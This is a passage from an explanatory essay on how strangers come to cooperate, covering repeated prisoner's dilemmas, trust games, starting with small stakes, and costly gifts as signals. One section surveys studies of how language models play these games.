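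A calculating Bill can work this out too. If he defects in the first round, he gets 3 but reveals that he is not a reciprocator, so he gets 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, for a total of 102. If he acts like a reciprocator for 80 rounds and then defects, he gets 160 + 3 + 19 = 182. So he also cooperates at first, even though he doesn't care about cooperation itself and Rose thinks he is probably not a reciprocator.

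The pretence loses its value as the end approaches, and cooperation breaks down. The full proof covers subtler plans than these but reaches a similar conclusion. Kreps and colleagues showed that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the chance that a player is a reciprocator and not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore cooperate in most rounds.

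Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model on people and found that it predicted their behaviour well. Doubt about the number of rounds can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages...* proves that cooperation becomes possible once the length of the game is not quite common knowledge.

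For complete strangers, the model's weak point is its assumption about what Bill believes about Rose. He has a reason to pretend to be a reciprocator only if he thinks she believes he may be one. If she has never heard of tit for tat, or suspects he is some quite different type, his early cooperation may not persuade her of anything. The model assumes that the players share a set of doubts about each other's motives instead of certainty, and this is still a kind of common prior.

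### Learning what a partner will respond to

Reciprocity is harder when a party doesn't know which of its actions the other will treat as cooperative, because trying one out may do damage. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give an example in which Alice has two actions and her partner, Bob, is one of two types. One type rewards the first action with 2 per round, and the other rewards the second. Both switch permanently to a safe option worth 1 to her if she ever makes the wrong choice. If Alice can't tell which type she has met, she can do no better than pick at random, which earns her an average of 1.5 per round.

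Alice can fall short even when Bob always forgives, meaning that whatever has happened before, if she commits to one action from now on, her long-run average payoff settles at a value that depends only on that action. In their main theorem, Loftin and Oliehoek proved that for any learning method, there is some forgiving Bob against whom Alice does worse than if she had always played the best single action. This holds even though she knows the payoffs, the game never ends, and only her long-run average counts.

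The proof uses a coordination game in which Alice gets 1 for matching Bob's action and 0 otherwise. If her method eventually settles on one action, Bob can move at random until she has almost certainly settled, and from then on match only an action that she is unlikely to have chosen. She would earn the full payoff by switching to that action, but she never tries it. If she never stops exploring, Bob can work out how long she is likely to stay with each action and start matching her only after that, so she always switches too soon. With ten actions, she can end up at least 0.32 per round below what the best action would have earned, and with many actions the guaranteed shortfall approaches one half.

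This Bob is very artificial. He knows Alice's learning method and is built to defeat it, and his own payoffs play no part in the proof. For some learning methods, no computer program could carry out his strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable method could succeed against every forgiving partner that is itself computable. They suggest assuming instead that Bob adapts rationally, given his beliefs about Alice. A stranger who gains from coordination would have little reason to behave like this Bob, but Alice can rule this out only by assuming something about the stranger's aims.

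### How people treat anonymous strangers

In the trust game of Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, each of 32 first movers received $10 and could send any part of it to an anonymous person in another room. The experimenters tripled the amount sent. First movers sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, which was about 30% of the tripled amount and less than the third they needed to break even.

*Trust Games: A Meta-Analysis* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 such experiments with more than 23,000 participants. First movers sent about half of their money, and second movers returned about 37% of what they received. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses these figures as a human baseline. If the money triples, a 37% return gives back $1.11 for every dollar sent, so the average first mover gains slightly, unlike in Berg and colleagues'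 experiment. In both cases, trusting an anonymous person is close to a fair bet in money terms.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player always does better by defecting, yet people cooperate about 37% of the time, according to another meta-analysis that Affonso cites. People also cooperate more when they expect to meet again. In the experiment in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, they were more likely to cooperate in the first round of a repeated game than in the first of a series of one-shot games, and the difference was largest among those who had scored well on reasoning ability.

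*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments in 15 populations, from foragers to wage earners. In one experiment, a person decided how much of a sum to give to an anonymous other. People gave more in places where households bought a larger share of their food, and where they followed a world religion such as Islam or Christianity. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that people learn to treat strangers well in societies that have ways of dealing with them. A party from outside any such society could not count on the same treatment.

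### Why be generous in a single meeting?

A tourist may tip a waiter in a country she never plans to visit again. As *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* points out, she has no legal duty to tip, the waiter can't repay her later and nobody she knows is watching.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*, attributed such behaviour to uncertainty. People can rarely be sure that they will never meet someone again, and cheating a possible long-term partner may lose them far more than being kind to someone who never returns. Evolution could therefore favour people who are generous even when they think a meeting is probably the only one.

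The cap game illustrates how strong this effect could be. Suppose Rose doesn't know whether this is her only meeting with Bill or the first of an expected ten. If they meet again and Bill reciprocates, she gains 8 by opening with cooperation. Otherwise she loses 1. Cooperating first is therefore better than constant defection if the chance of both conditions holding is above one in nine. If half of all people are reciprocators, she should give Bill her goods whenever she thinks the chance of further meetings is above 22%, so she should do it even if she is 75% sure she will never see him again.

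The arithmetic holds for anyone who is unsure whether they will meet the other party again. It is less clear that it explains behavior in laboratory experiments, where experimenters tell people that they will meet only once. Delton and colleagues argue that evolution shaped how people act on such beliefs when the beliefs were often wrong, so some generosity persists even when people accept what they are told.

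*Rethinking spontaneous giving* questions a related idea, that people automatically carry cooperative habits from daily life into one-shot games. To apply a habit, people must notice that the new situation resembles the old one, which may take some effort. In its experiments, extreme time pressure made people more selfish, which is hard to reconcile with generosity being a reflex.

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) find in *Super-additive cooperation* that repeated meetings alone do not reliably produce cooperation in their models, because "ambiguous reciprocity", a class of strategies that earlier models usually left out, undermines it. Competition between groups alone does not reliably produce cooperation either, but the two together do. The strategies that evolve often cooperate with members of their own group but not with outsiders, and people in an experiment in Papua New Guinea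 behaved the same way. If this is right, past repeated dealings may have made people generous towards some strangers but wary of those who seem to belong to another group.

A rival explanation is partner choice. Rauwolf and Bryson (2018), in *Expectations of Fairness and Trust Co-Evolve in Environments of Partial Information*, simulated 500 investors and 500 trustees playing one-shot trust games over many generations. Investors could choose among several trustees and sometimes knew how much a trustee would return. Investors evolved high levels of trust, even towards trustees they knew nothing about. Trustees had to be fairly honest because some investors would know their record, and their honesty also protected investors who didn't.

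That protection disappears if information is too scarce. When investors had only one possible partner, trust began to fail once the chance of knowing that partner's record dropped below about 30%. The chance is zero when two parties first meet and neither they nor their acquaintances know anything about the other. Delton and colleagues' argument fits this case better, since it requires only some prospect of meeting again and some chance that the other party reciprocates.

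### Language models as strangers

Language models now play the same games, and their opening moves vary widely with the conditions. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older GPT-4o. Its prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the cap game and neutral labels for the two actions, and each model was instructed to maximise its own points.

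In single games, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o often cooperated. In the repeated version, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. In two other versions, the models changed partners every round but could see how their current partner had recently played. In one of these, they could also see records of recent play by that partner's former partners. The table gives the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, where 1 means everyone defects and 2 means everyone cooperates. It also gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved across four games.

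| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma payoff | Share of possible gain, four games |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 1.10 | 7% |
| Same partner each round | 1.77 | 59% |
| New partners, own records visible | 1.41 | 32% |
| New partners, wider records visible | 1.36 | 23% |

Repetition helped much less when partners changed, even though a cheat's next partner could see what it had done. Extra information made the results slightly worse. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the records may have become clutter, and that the models had no way to agree on how to interpret them. A defection on a model's record may be an attempt to exploit an honest partner or a fair punishment of a cheat. When partners changed, the models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet.

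The models also seem to cooperate regardless of how long a relationship is likely to last. By the formula for the cap game, a friendly opening requires a 43% chance of meeting a reciprocator when the continuation probability is 0.7, but only 11% when it is 0.9. Yet when Tewolde and colleagues varied the continuation probability from 0.7 to 0.9, the average payoff with a fixed partner stayed between 1.77 and 1.86. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier work with the same result, and notes that the continuation probability is the strongest influence on how much people cooperate in repeated games.

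Affonso's study tested 25 models in ten-round games, with the length announced in advance. The prompt contained the rules, the history so far and a request for a choice. Cooperation rates across models ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in at least 99% of first rounds and about 57% of last rounds, whereas people cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and never in the last, much like the calculating Bill in Kreps and colleagues' model. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round.

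A party that had dealt with one version of a company's model would know little about how the next one will behave. Cooperation fell from 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) reported a "cooperative bias" in four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. This does not necessarily contradict CoopEval, because the models wrote whole strategies instead of choosing moves. Zúñiga Bolívar asked each model for strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, had it turn them into computer code, and let the programs play matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated evolution, starting with four agents of each attitude and letting the more successful attitudes spread until only one was left.

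The cooperative attitude took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. The neutral attitude did so in the other two, in one case only narrowly. The "bias" is therefore mainly a finding about which attitudes succeed in long relationships, and it agrees with CoopEval's result for fixed partners. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models became more common, the gain from repetition rose from 59% to 99% of the maximum. Without repetition or any other aid to cooperation, the gain fell to 2%.

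Zúñiga Bolívar's result was also fragile. When 10% of moves went wrong at random, aggressive strategies took over more often in all twelve combinations. With the same error rate and eight of the twelve agents aggressive at the start, aggressive strategies took over in 52% to 77% of runs.

Match length matters most for a first move. Over 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two cooperators earn 3,000 points each, while a player who cooperates first with a constant defector loses only one point. In CoopEval's single games, a player who cooperates with a defector loses the same point and has no later round to make up for it.

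## Starting with small stakes

In the repeated games described so far, the stakes are the same in every meeting. Real parties can often start smaller and raise the stakes only while things go well. Like trading in equal parcels, this limits what a cheat can take, but it also makes the first exchange a test of the other party. How much the test reveals depends on what that party expects to come after it.

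### Two exchanges of different sizes

Suppose Rose and Bill play the cap game twice, with every payoff multiplied by a stake, *s*₁ in the first stage and *s*₂ in the second. Bill cooperates until Rose betrays him. Rose is selfish, so she will defect in the second stage whatever happens and only has to decide what to do in the first.

If she cooperates first, she gets 2*s*₁ and then 3*s*₂. If she defects at once, she gets 3*s*₁ and then only *s*₂, because Bill defects too. Cooperating first is better for her when

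2*s*₁ + 3*s*₂ > 3*s*₁ + *s*₂, which simplifies to *s*₂ > *s*₁/2.

| First stake | Second stake | Rose cooperates, then defects | Rose defects twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 11 | 6 |

If the first exchange is the smaller one, a selfish Rose behaves well in it, and Bill cannot tell her from an honest partner. To make her reveal her selfishness in the first exchange, he would have to stake more than twice as much in it as in the second, and he would then lose most of his total stake.

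People often recommend starting small for two reasons. It can sort players, because cheats reveal themselves while little is at stake. It can also give a cheat a reason to behave for a while, in the hope of a bigger prize later. In the two-stage game, no pair of stakes can produce both effects in the same selfish player.

A small first stake also makes it easier for a suspicious party to begin. Suppose Rose thinks there is a probability *q* that Bill will cooperate until betrayed, and that otherwise he will always defect. If she cooperates first, she gains 2*s*₂ − *s*₁ if Bill is a cooperator and loses *s*₁ if he is a defector, so cooperating is worthwhile if *q* is above *s*₁/(2*s*₂). This threshold is 50% when the stakes are equal, but only 5% when the second stake is ten times the first.

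### Why the stakes have to rise slowly

The economist Joel Watson showed how both benefits can appear in a longer relationship. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), he modelled a partnership in which neither side knows whether the other is a good type, willing to cooperate indefinitely with another good type, or a bad type, which will betray sooner or later. The partners jointly set the stakes over time, and each decides at every moment whether to cooperate or betray. A betrayal ends the relationship. In a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, he found that two good types can reach lasting cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at the start.

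This is easier to follow in a later version with uncertainty on only one side. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses a game in which one party, say Rose, sets the stakes in each period and the other, Bill, then cooperates or betrays her. At full stakes, each gains 1 per period of cooperation and gives each period 0.9 times the weight of the one before, so cooperating forever is worth 10. Bill is a good type if he could get less than 10 by betraying Rose at full stakes, and a bad type if he could get 20. Lower stakes reduce all these payoffs in proportion.

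Suppose Rose plans a single test at a tenth of full stakes, followed by full stakes if Bill passes. A bad Bill who betrays her during the test gets 2. If he waits, he gets 0.1 now and 20 in the next period, which together are worth 18.1 now, so he passes the test. He would fail it only if its stakes were 95% of full stakes or more.

Rose can do better by raising the stakes a little at a time. If the current stake is *a* and the next will be *g* times as large, betraying now gives Bill 20*a*, while waiting one period gives him *a* + 0.9 × 20*ga*. He prefers to wait if *g* is above 19/18, a rise of more than about 5.6% per period. For a milder bad type who could get only 12 by betraying, the threshold is about 1.9%. So the more tempted an untrustworthy partner is to cheat, the sooner he betrays her.

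Suppose Rose is 99% sure that Bill is the bad type with 20 to gain, and that she would lose 3 if betrayed at full stakes. If she starts at full stakes, a bad Bill betrays her immediately, and she loses almost 2.9 on average. Instead, she opens at about a third of full stakes and raises them by 5.6% per period, reaching the maximum in period 21. A bad Bill now does equally well by betraying in any of these periods, so he may choose one at random. Suppose his choice leaves Rose with a 20% chance of betrayal each period. For each unit at stake, she then has an 80% chance of gaining 1 and a 20% chance of losing 3, an average gain of 0.2 per period. After 20 periods without a betrayal, she can be 87% sure that he is a good type.

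Rose is willing to run this long test because bad types cooperate while they wait, and what she gains from their cooperation offsets the risk that they will stop. If she were even more pessimistic, she would need more periods and so a lower opening stake. Bill doesn't have to randomise, because Hua and Watson allow for a range of bad types, and those with different temptations can betray in different periods.

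Partners who have passed several rounds may want to abandon the schedule and move faster. Watson therefore looked for a plan that partners would keep to even if they could revise it, and found that only one equilibrium meets a strong version of this requirement. In that equilibrium, the partners start small. Without the requirement, the best equilibria for the partners still generally start small, but good and bad types separate quickly.

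I think the version in which one side sets the stakes is more useful for strangers. Parties with no common language can hardly agree on a schedule, but one of them can offer a little and then a little more. The model still assumes that both sides know how common each type is, which brings back the problem of the common prior. A bad type who expects the stakes to jump will wait for the jump, even if the first party never planned one.

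### People playing for two stages

In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) tested starting with small stakes on 110 people. Each played 20 games, always with a new anonymous partner. A game consisted of two prisoner's dilemmas in a row, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 multiplied by that stage's stake. The two stakes always added up to the same total, but a computer varied the second stage's share. The two players' combined payoff could range from 20 to 60.

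| Share of stakes in second stage | Cooperated in first stage | Cooperated in second stage | Average combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

With these payoffs, a selfish player whose partner cooperates until betrayed should cooperate in the first stage if the second stage holds more than 25% of the stakes. First-stage cooperation rose with the second stage's share, but only once that share reached about 40%, as one would expect if players doubted that their partners would cooperate this way.

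Much of that early cooperation did not last into the second stage. In the games with something at stake in both stages, both players cooperated in the first stage 232 times. Both cooperated again in only 26 of those games, and both defected in 127. When the stakes in the second stage were large, players often exploited the trust they had built in the first.

Payoffs were highest when the second stake was one and a half to two times the first. Andreoni and Samuelson explain this with a model in which people differ in how likely a partner must be to cooperate before they want to do the same. Moving stakes to the second stage makes it safer to cooperate in the first, but if too much moves, almost everyone cooperates in the first stage and their cooperation reveals nothing. Players earned 35% more under the best split than under the worst, but little more than half of the maximum.

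In those games the players could not choose the stakes. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had both partners name the split they wanted, and a computer picked one of the two requests. In the 20-round sessions, 36% of players started small on average in the first six rounds, and 54% did in the last six. In a 40-round session, the share rose from 45% to 64%. More players started small as they gained experience, though many never did.

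The best split was again 60% of the stakes in the second stage, but it now paid better. Among games with 40% to 60% of the stakes in the second stage, payoffs in the last ten rounds were about 19% higher than when the computer chose the stakes. This may be because cooperative people ask for such splits, or because their partners learn something from the request.

The design helps to separate the two, because a player who asked for one fairly even split and was given another knew that the partner had asked for it. In the last ten rounds, such players were about 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate first than players who could see that their partner wanted something very different. Over all 20 rounds there was hardly any difference, so if the request was a signal, players needed practice to read it.

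### When caution wastes time

A small start also uses up rounds that two honest partners could have spent trading at full scale. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) measured this loss in an experiment with 684 students. They used a repeated trust game in which a "sender" could offer a "receiver" no, low, medium or high trust. In a second version, the sender could offer only no trust or high trust. Each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another, so a match lasted four rounds on average.

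In each round of the baseline game, a sender who offered high trust gained 32 if the receiver returned it and lost 24 if the receiver did not. Over four rounds, the gain could reach 128. By the break-even formula, a sender who stops after a betrayal should therefore offer high trust if the chance of an honest receiver is above 24/(128 + 24), or about 16%. Kartal and colleagues raised this threshold by changing the sender's payoffs. In every version, one of the eight receivers was a computer that always returned trust, and in the last version three more were computers that never did. The results are on a scale where 0 means the pair did no better than with no trust and 1 means full cooperation.

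| Version | Chance of honesty needed for high trust | Result with gradual trust | Result with all-or-nothing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Betrayal loses more | 26% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Returned trust gains less | 33% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Returned trust gains less, three computer cheats | 33% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The option of starting small helped only in the last version, where senders without it mostly refused to trust at all. It did harm in the baseline version. Senders would have trusted fully if they had to choose between full trust and none, but two thirds opened with low trust when they had that option. It made no clear difference in the second and third versions.

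Receivers' behavior also fit the theory of the waiting cheat. In the first round of the baseline game, human receivers returned low trust 59% of the time but high trust only 24%. Some of those who returned the small amount were probably hoping to be sent a larger one.

These results favour a small start for parties that know very little about each other, since they have the least reason to think a partner is honest. But if the chance of honesty is tiny and the match is short, even a small amount of trust is not worth the risk.

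Raising the stakes gradually can help even when nobody has a reason to cheat. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) ran a stag hunt in groups of several players in *One Step at a Time*. In each of 12 periods, everyone chose whether to contribute a fixed amount, and contributors got a return only if the whole group contributed. All groups faced the same high stake in the last six periods, but their stakes differed in the first six.

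| First six periods | Groups that succeeded in the last period |
|---|---|
| High stake throughout | 16.7% |
| Low stake throughout, then a jump | 33.3% |
| Stake rising step by step | 61.1% |

Players waiting to cheat therefore cannot explain why the jump did so badly. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to players' beliefs about each other. In a further experiment, they asked players how likely the others were to contribute. The answers depended on the initial stake and then on how each period turned out. A group that has climbed slowly has just succeeded at a stake almost as large as the next one, so it has better evidence about large contributions than a group that has managed only small ones.

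The confidence partly carried over to new people. When the experimenters reshuffled everyone into new groups, players from the step-by-step groups were at first 12 percentage points more likely to contribute than other players. They contributed less once they found that their new partners were not contributing.

In all these experiments, both sides saw the stakes as numbers of points. Real strangers may disagree about what is small. A sack of salt could be worth little to the trader who sends it but be a month's supply for whoever finds it. The trader's cautious test would then be a large temptation to the finder.

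### Trial orders to unfamiliar suppliers

*Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) starts from interviews with American buyers, who often placed a small order for a simple product with a new supplier in a poorer country before committing to anything larger. The buyers cared most about the people in charge. One of them explained, "I do not invest in plant X but in Mr. Y."

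In Rauch and Watson's model, a buyer who has found a supplier can invest in the large project at once, place a trial order or go back to searching. Suppose the project requires an investment of 60 and brings in 100 if the supplier is capable, but nothing otherwise. A trial order costs 2 and shows for certain whether the supplier is capable, but it delays the project by one period, which reduces its value by 5%. For simplicity, assume that going back to searching is worth nothing.

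| Chance that the supplier is capable | Invest at once | Trial order first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −55 | −0.1 |
| 70% | 10 | 24.6 |
| 95% | 35 | 34.1 |

The buyer should walk away from the first supplier, test the second and invest in the third straight away. Rauch and Watson proved more generally that trials suit partners in the middle range, like the second supplier, and that the case for a trial is stronger when the project is riskier.

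They also found that buyers should test more suppliers when finding new ones is expensive. A buyer who is testing a bad supplier is not looking for a good one, but that delay matters less if searching is hardly worth the trouble anyway.

The trial order in this model mostly tests ability, and a small order is a better test of ability than of honesty. A supplier who cannot sew a straight seam will fail a small order as surely as a large one, but a dishonest supplier can fill the trial order perfectly and deliver rubbish the next time.

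### Cheats who move on

All this assumes that a cheat loses something when the relationship ends. If there are plenty of other strangers and no one passes on a warning, the cheat can take what it is offered and start again with someone new.

Suppose full cooperation gains each partner 1 per period, while cheating at full stakes gains the cheat 3 and loses the victim 3. As before, each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so staying in a cooperative partnership is worth 10. If new partners also start at full stakes, a cheat gets 3 now and a new partnership worth 10 in the next period, for a total of 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. This is more than the 10 from staying, so everyone has a reason to cheat.

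Two papers from 1996 gave much the same answer, that people lose by changing partners because they must start slowly again. In the example, suppose every new pair spends three periods at a tenth of full stakes. A new partnership is then worth only about 7.6, and a cheat who leaves for one gets 3 + 0.9 × 7.6, or about 9.8, which is less than the 10 from staying. Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, compares the poor early payoffs to a "bond" that each partner has to post. The cheat forfeits this bond by having to begin again, so no court or gossip is necessary.

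The weakness of this arrangement is that two calculating partners who have just met would both prefer to skip the slow start. They can safely begin at full stakes as long as everyone else starts slowly, because neither would then gain by cheating and leaving. But if every pair does this, new partners are as good as old ones, and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, removed the temptation to skip the slow start by adding people who care only about the present and therefore always cheat. Kranton similarly found that the temptation disappears if partners are unsure enough about how much the other values the future. Each pair then has its own reason for caution, because the partners want to find out whom they are dealing with.

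Suppose 60% of the strangers looking for a partner are habitual cheats. An honest party that opened at full stakes would lose 1.4 on average in the first period, so it prefers to start with a small test. A single period at a tenth of full stakes is enough to expose the habitual cheats, because they cheat at the first opportunity, and to deter the calculating ones. Someone who leaves a good partner will probably meet several cheats before finding another, so starting again is worth only about 7.5, and cheating at full stakes comes to slightly less than 10.

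If only 10% were habitual cheats, new pairs would go straight to full stakes, and a calculating partner would do better by cheating and moving on to someone new. So in this model, cooperation among the others depends on there being enough habitual cheats.

In *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, Ghosh and Ray (2023) return to the model and connect it to the "testing loans" that lenders give new clients. They also cite studies from Thailand, Vietnam and Madagascar in which business partners get better terms the longer they have dealt with each other. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if lenders were just learning which clients could repay.

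Starting small works only if partners can choose to stay together. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Anonymous Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that under fairly general conditions, cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is impossible when anonymous players meet a random partner every time and some players may always take the same action. By contrast, Rob and Yang (2005), in *Long-Term Relationships as Safeguards*, found that the option of keeping a partner makes cooperation easier to reach, even when some players always defect and no information about past behaviour circulates.

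The problem is milder for two isolated strangers. The objection does not apply if a cheat has nobody else to go to. If it does, those others need not have agreed on a custom of starting small, as long as each is suspicious enough to want a test for its own protection. But a slow start cannot stop a cheat that wants nothing beyond first exchanges. In the example, such a cheat collects 0.3 from every honest stranger it meets, and the small stakes only spare each stranger a loss of 3.

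## Signals of good intent and what makes them credible

Small stakes limit how much a cheat can take from a stranger but do not stop the cheat from trying. An honest party would do better if it could show its honesty at the outset by doing something a cheat would not find worth copying. The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic of such acts in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his example.

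Suppose employers would pay 2 to a productive worker and 1 to an unproductive one, but cannot tell them apart. Earning a diploma takes the unproductive worker more effort, so he would need 1.5 in extra pay to make it worthwhile, while the productive worker would need only 0.75. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a diploma and 1 to anyone without, the diploma raises pay by 1, and only the productive worker will get one. Employers can therefore rely on the diploma even if the course teaches nothing useful.

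The diploma is a *separating signal*, an act that is worthwhile for one type of sender but not for another. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a *separating equilibrium* as one in which different types send different signals. In a *pooling equilibrium*, all types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing from it. Between strangers, the relevant types are cooperators and cheats, and the usual candidate for a signal is a gift.

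### What a gift can prove

Suppose Bill can give Rose a gift before they swap caps, and she will hand over her cap only if he does. If she doesn't trust him, they both keep their caps and he gets 1. If she does, he gets 2 if he is a cooperator and 3 if he is a cheat. Being trusted is therefore worth 1 to a cooperator and 2 to a cheat.

| What the gift costs Bill | Cooperator gives it | Cheat gives it |
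|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Between 1 and 2 | No | Yes |
| More than 2 | No | No |

There is no price at which a cooperator would give the gift and a cheat would not. If the gift cost 1.5, only a cheat would give it, so Rose should take it as proof that Bill meant to rob her. A gift can distinguish a cooperator from a cheat only if it costs the cooperator less than it costs the cheat, or brings him more.

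A cooperator gains more from Rose's trust if he expects to meet her again. If each meeting has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, Rose and Bill can expect ten meetings. Her trust is worth 1 to a cooperator at each meeting, or 10 in all, but still only 2 to a cheat if she drops him after his first betrayal. Only a cooperator therefore gains by giving a gift that costs him between 2 and 10. If the probability of another meeting is δ, trust is worth 1/(1 − δ) to a cooperator. This is no more than 2 when δ is 0.5 or less, so no gift can then separate cooperators from cheats.

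The cheat in this example must value the ten future meetings less than a cooperator does. Someone who valued them equally would rather have 10 than 2 and would behave well. The gift therefore screens out parties that plan to leave or care little about what comes later. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from earlier work on courtship, where an expensive courtship is worthwhile for a suitor who intends to stay but not for one who intends to desert.

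Gifts of this kind also use up part of what the honest party hoped to gain. With ten expected meetings, Rose should open with cooperation even without a gift if she thinks the chance that Bill is a reciprocator is above one in nine. Bill has a reason to signal with a gift only if she thinks the chance is lower than that.

### Why the gift may need to be useless

In many societies, partners exchange gifts at the start of a relationship. Carmichael and Macleod (1997), in *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation*, showed that this custom can support trust even though people are free to leave one partner for another. They concluded that the custom is useful even though the gifts themselves may have little practical use.

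The reason is clearest with a cheat who moves from partner to partner. Let *g* be what each person loses in an exchange of gifts, and suppose everyone else in the population is a cooperator. Over an average of ten rounds, a cooperator in the cap game loses *g* once and gets 2 per round, for a total of 20 − *g*. The cheat gets 3 per round but needs a new partner each time, so his total is 30 − 10*g*. The cooperator does better if *g* is above about 1.1. The cooperator also does better than someone who never gives or cooperates, and so gets 1 per round, if *g* is below 10. These limits match the general formula in *Gift Giving Between Computational Agents in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Corbett, 2008).

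But *g* is the price of the gift given minus the value of the gift received. If Rose and Bill exchange knives that cost 5 and are worth 4.5 to the recipient, each loses only 0.5, and the wandering cheat comes out ahead. If they exchange flowers that cost 5 and are worth 0.5, each loses 4.5.

A gift should also be hard to reuse, so cut flowers are safer than a gold ring. A cheat who can pass on the last partner's present to the next one has to buy only one gift, and Corbett notes that such "recyclers" can take over the population.

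In Corbett's simulations, cooperators and cheats all give the same gift, so recipients can't learn anything about the giver from it. Like Kranton's "bond", the gift is required to start a partnership, so a cheat has to give another one to each new partner.

This version depends on a custom that two strangers may not share. Each has to know that partners exchange gifts and roughly how large a gift is enough. The receiver also needs some idea of how much the giver sacrificed for it. A shell necklace may have taken a month to make or may be one of thousands, and someone who has never seen the giver's country cannot tell which.

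### Help from someone with a stake in you

Barclay and colleagues describe a signal that works even if the parties never meet again. It reveals the sender's *stake* in the receiver, meaning how much the sender gains or loses when the receiver does well. A sender with a stake of 0.5 values a gain to the receiver half as much as the same gain to itself, while one with a stake of −1 gains as much as the receiver loses.

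In one model, the sender can first help the receiver at some loss to itself. The receiver then decides whether to trust the sender, and a trusted sender either honors that trust or betrays it. Each side knows its own stake in the other but not the other's stake in it.

In the cap game, with payoffs measured relative to no swap, Bill and Rose each gain 1 if he repays her trust. If he betrays it, he gains 2 and she loses 1. With a stake *V* in her welfare, repaying is worth 1 + *V* to him and betraying is worth 2 − *V*, so he repays if *V* is above 0.5. The most he would give up for an act that earns her trust also depends on how much the act benefits her.

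| Bill's stake in Rose | What he does if trusted | Most he would pay for help worth 2 to her | Most he would pay for a useless gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Repays | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | Betrays | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 0 | Betrays | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −1 | Betrays | 1.0 | 3.0 |

If Rose trusts only people who give up 2.5 to help her, everyone who would repay her is willing to give that help and nobody who would betray her is. Because the helper gives up more than she gains, even a devoted friend would help her this way only to win her trust.

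The useless gift has the opposite effect. Bill would be most willing to give it if he were Rose's enemy, because he would gain from cheating her and also enjoy her loss. Barclay and colleagues find that a useless gift can work, but only when cheating is less tempting. If a betrayal gained Bill 1.2 instead of 2, a friend with a stake of 0.5 would spend up to 1.5 on a useless gift, and someone indifferent to Rose would spend only up to 1.2. An enemy with a stake of −1 would still spend up to 2.2.

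Useless presents can deter partners who plan to leave early, but a party that fears malice should look for real help, which an enemy would be reluctant to give.

Barclay and colleagues drew the idea partly from the Martu, Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert. Martu women who hunt small animals share the meat with everyone at the camp, and the best hunters often keep only a small part of their catch. Women who share more generously tend to pair up with other generous hunters. Their reputation depends on the share of the catch they give away and not just the amount, which fits the idea that people judge a gift by what the giver sacrifices.

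Martu hunters live together and depend on each other, but it is less obvious why a stranger would have a stake in anyone. Barclay and colleagues say that, kinship aside, the sender must depend on the receiver in some way in the future, though the two need not deal with each other directly. A trader who hopes to find a thriving port on the next voyage has such a stake in the people who live there. So does anyone who cares about the welfare of others, whoever they are.

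### An experiment with erasers and rubber bands

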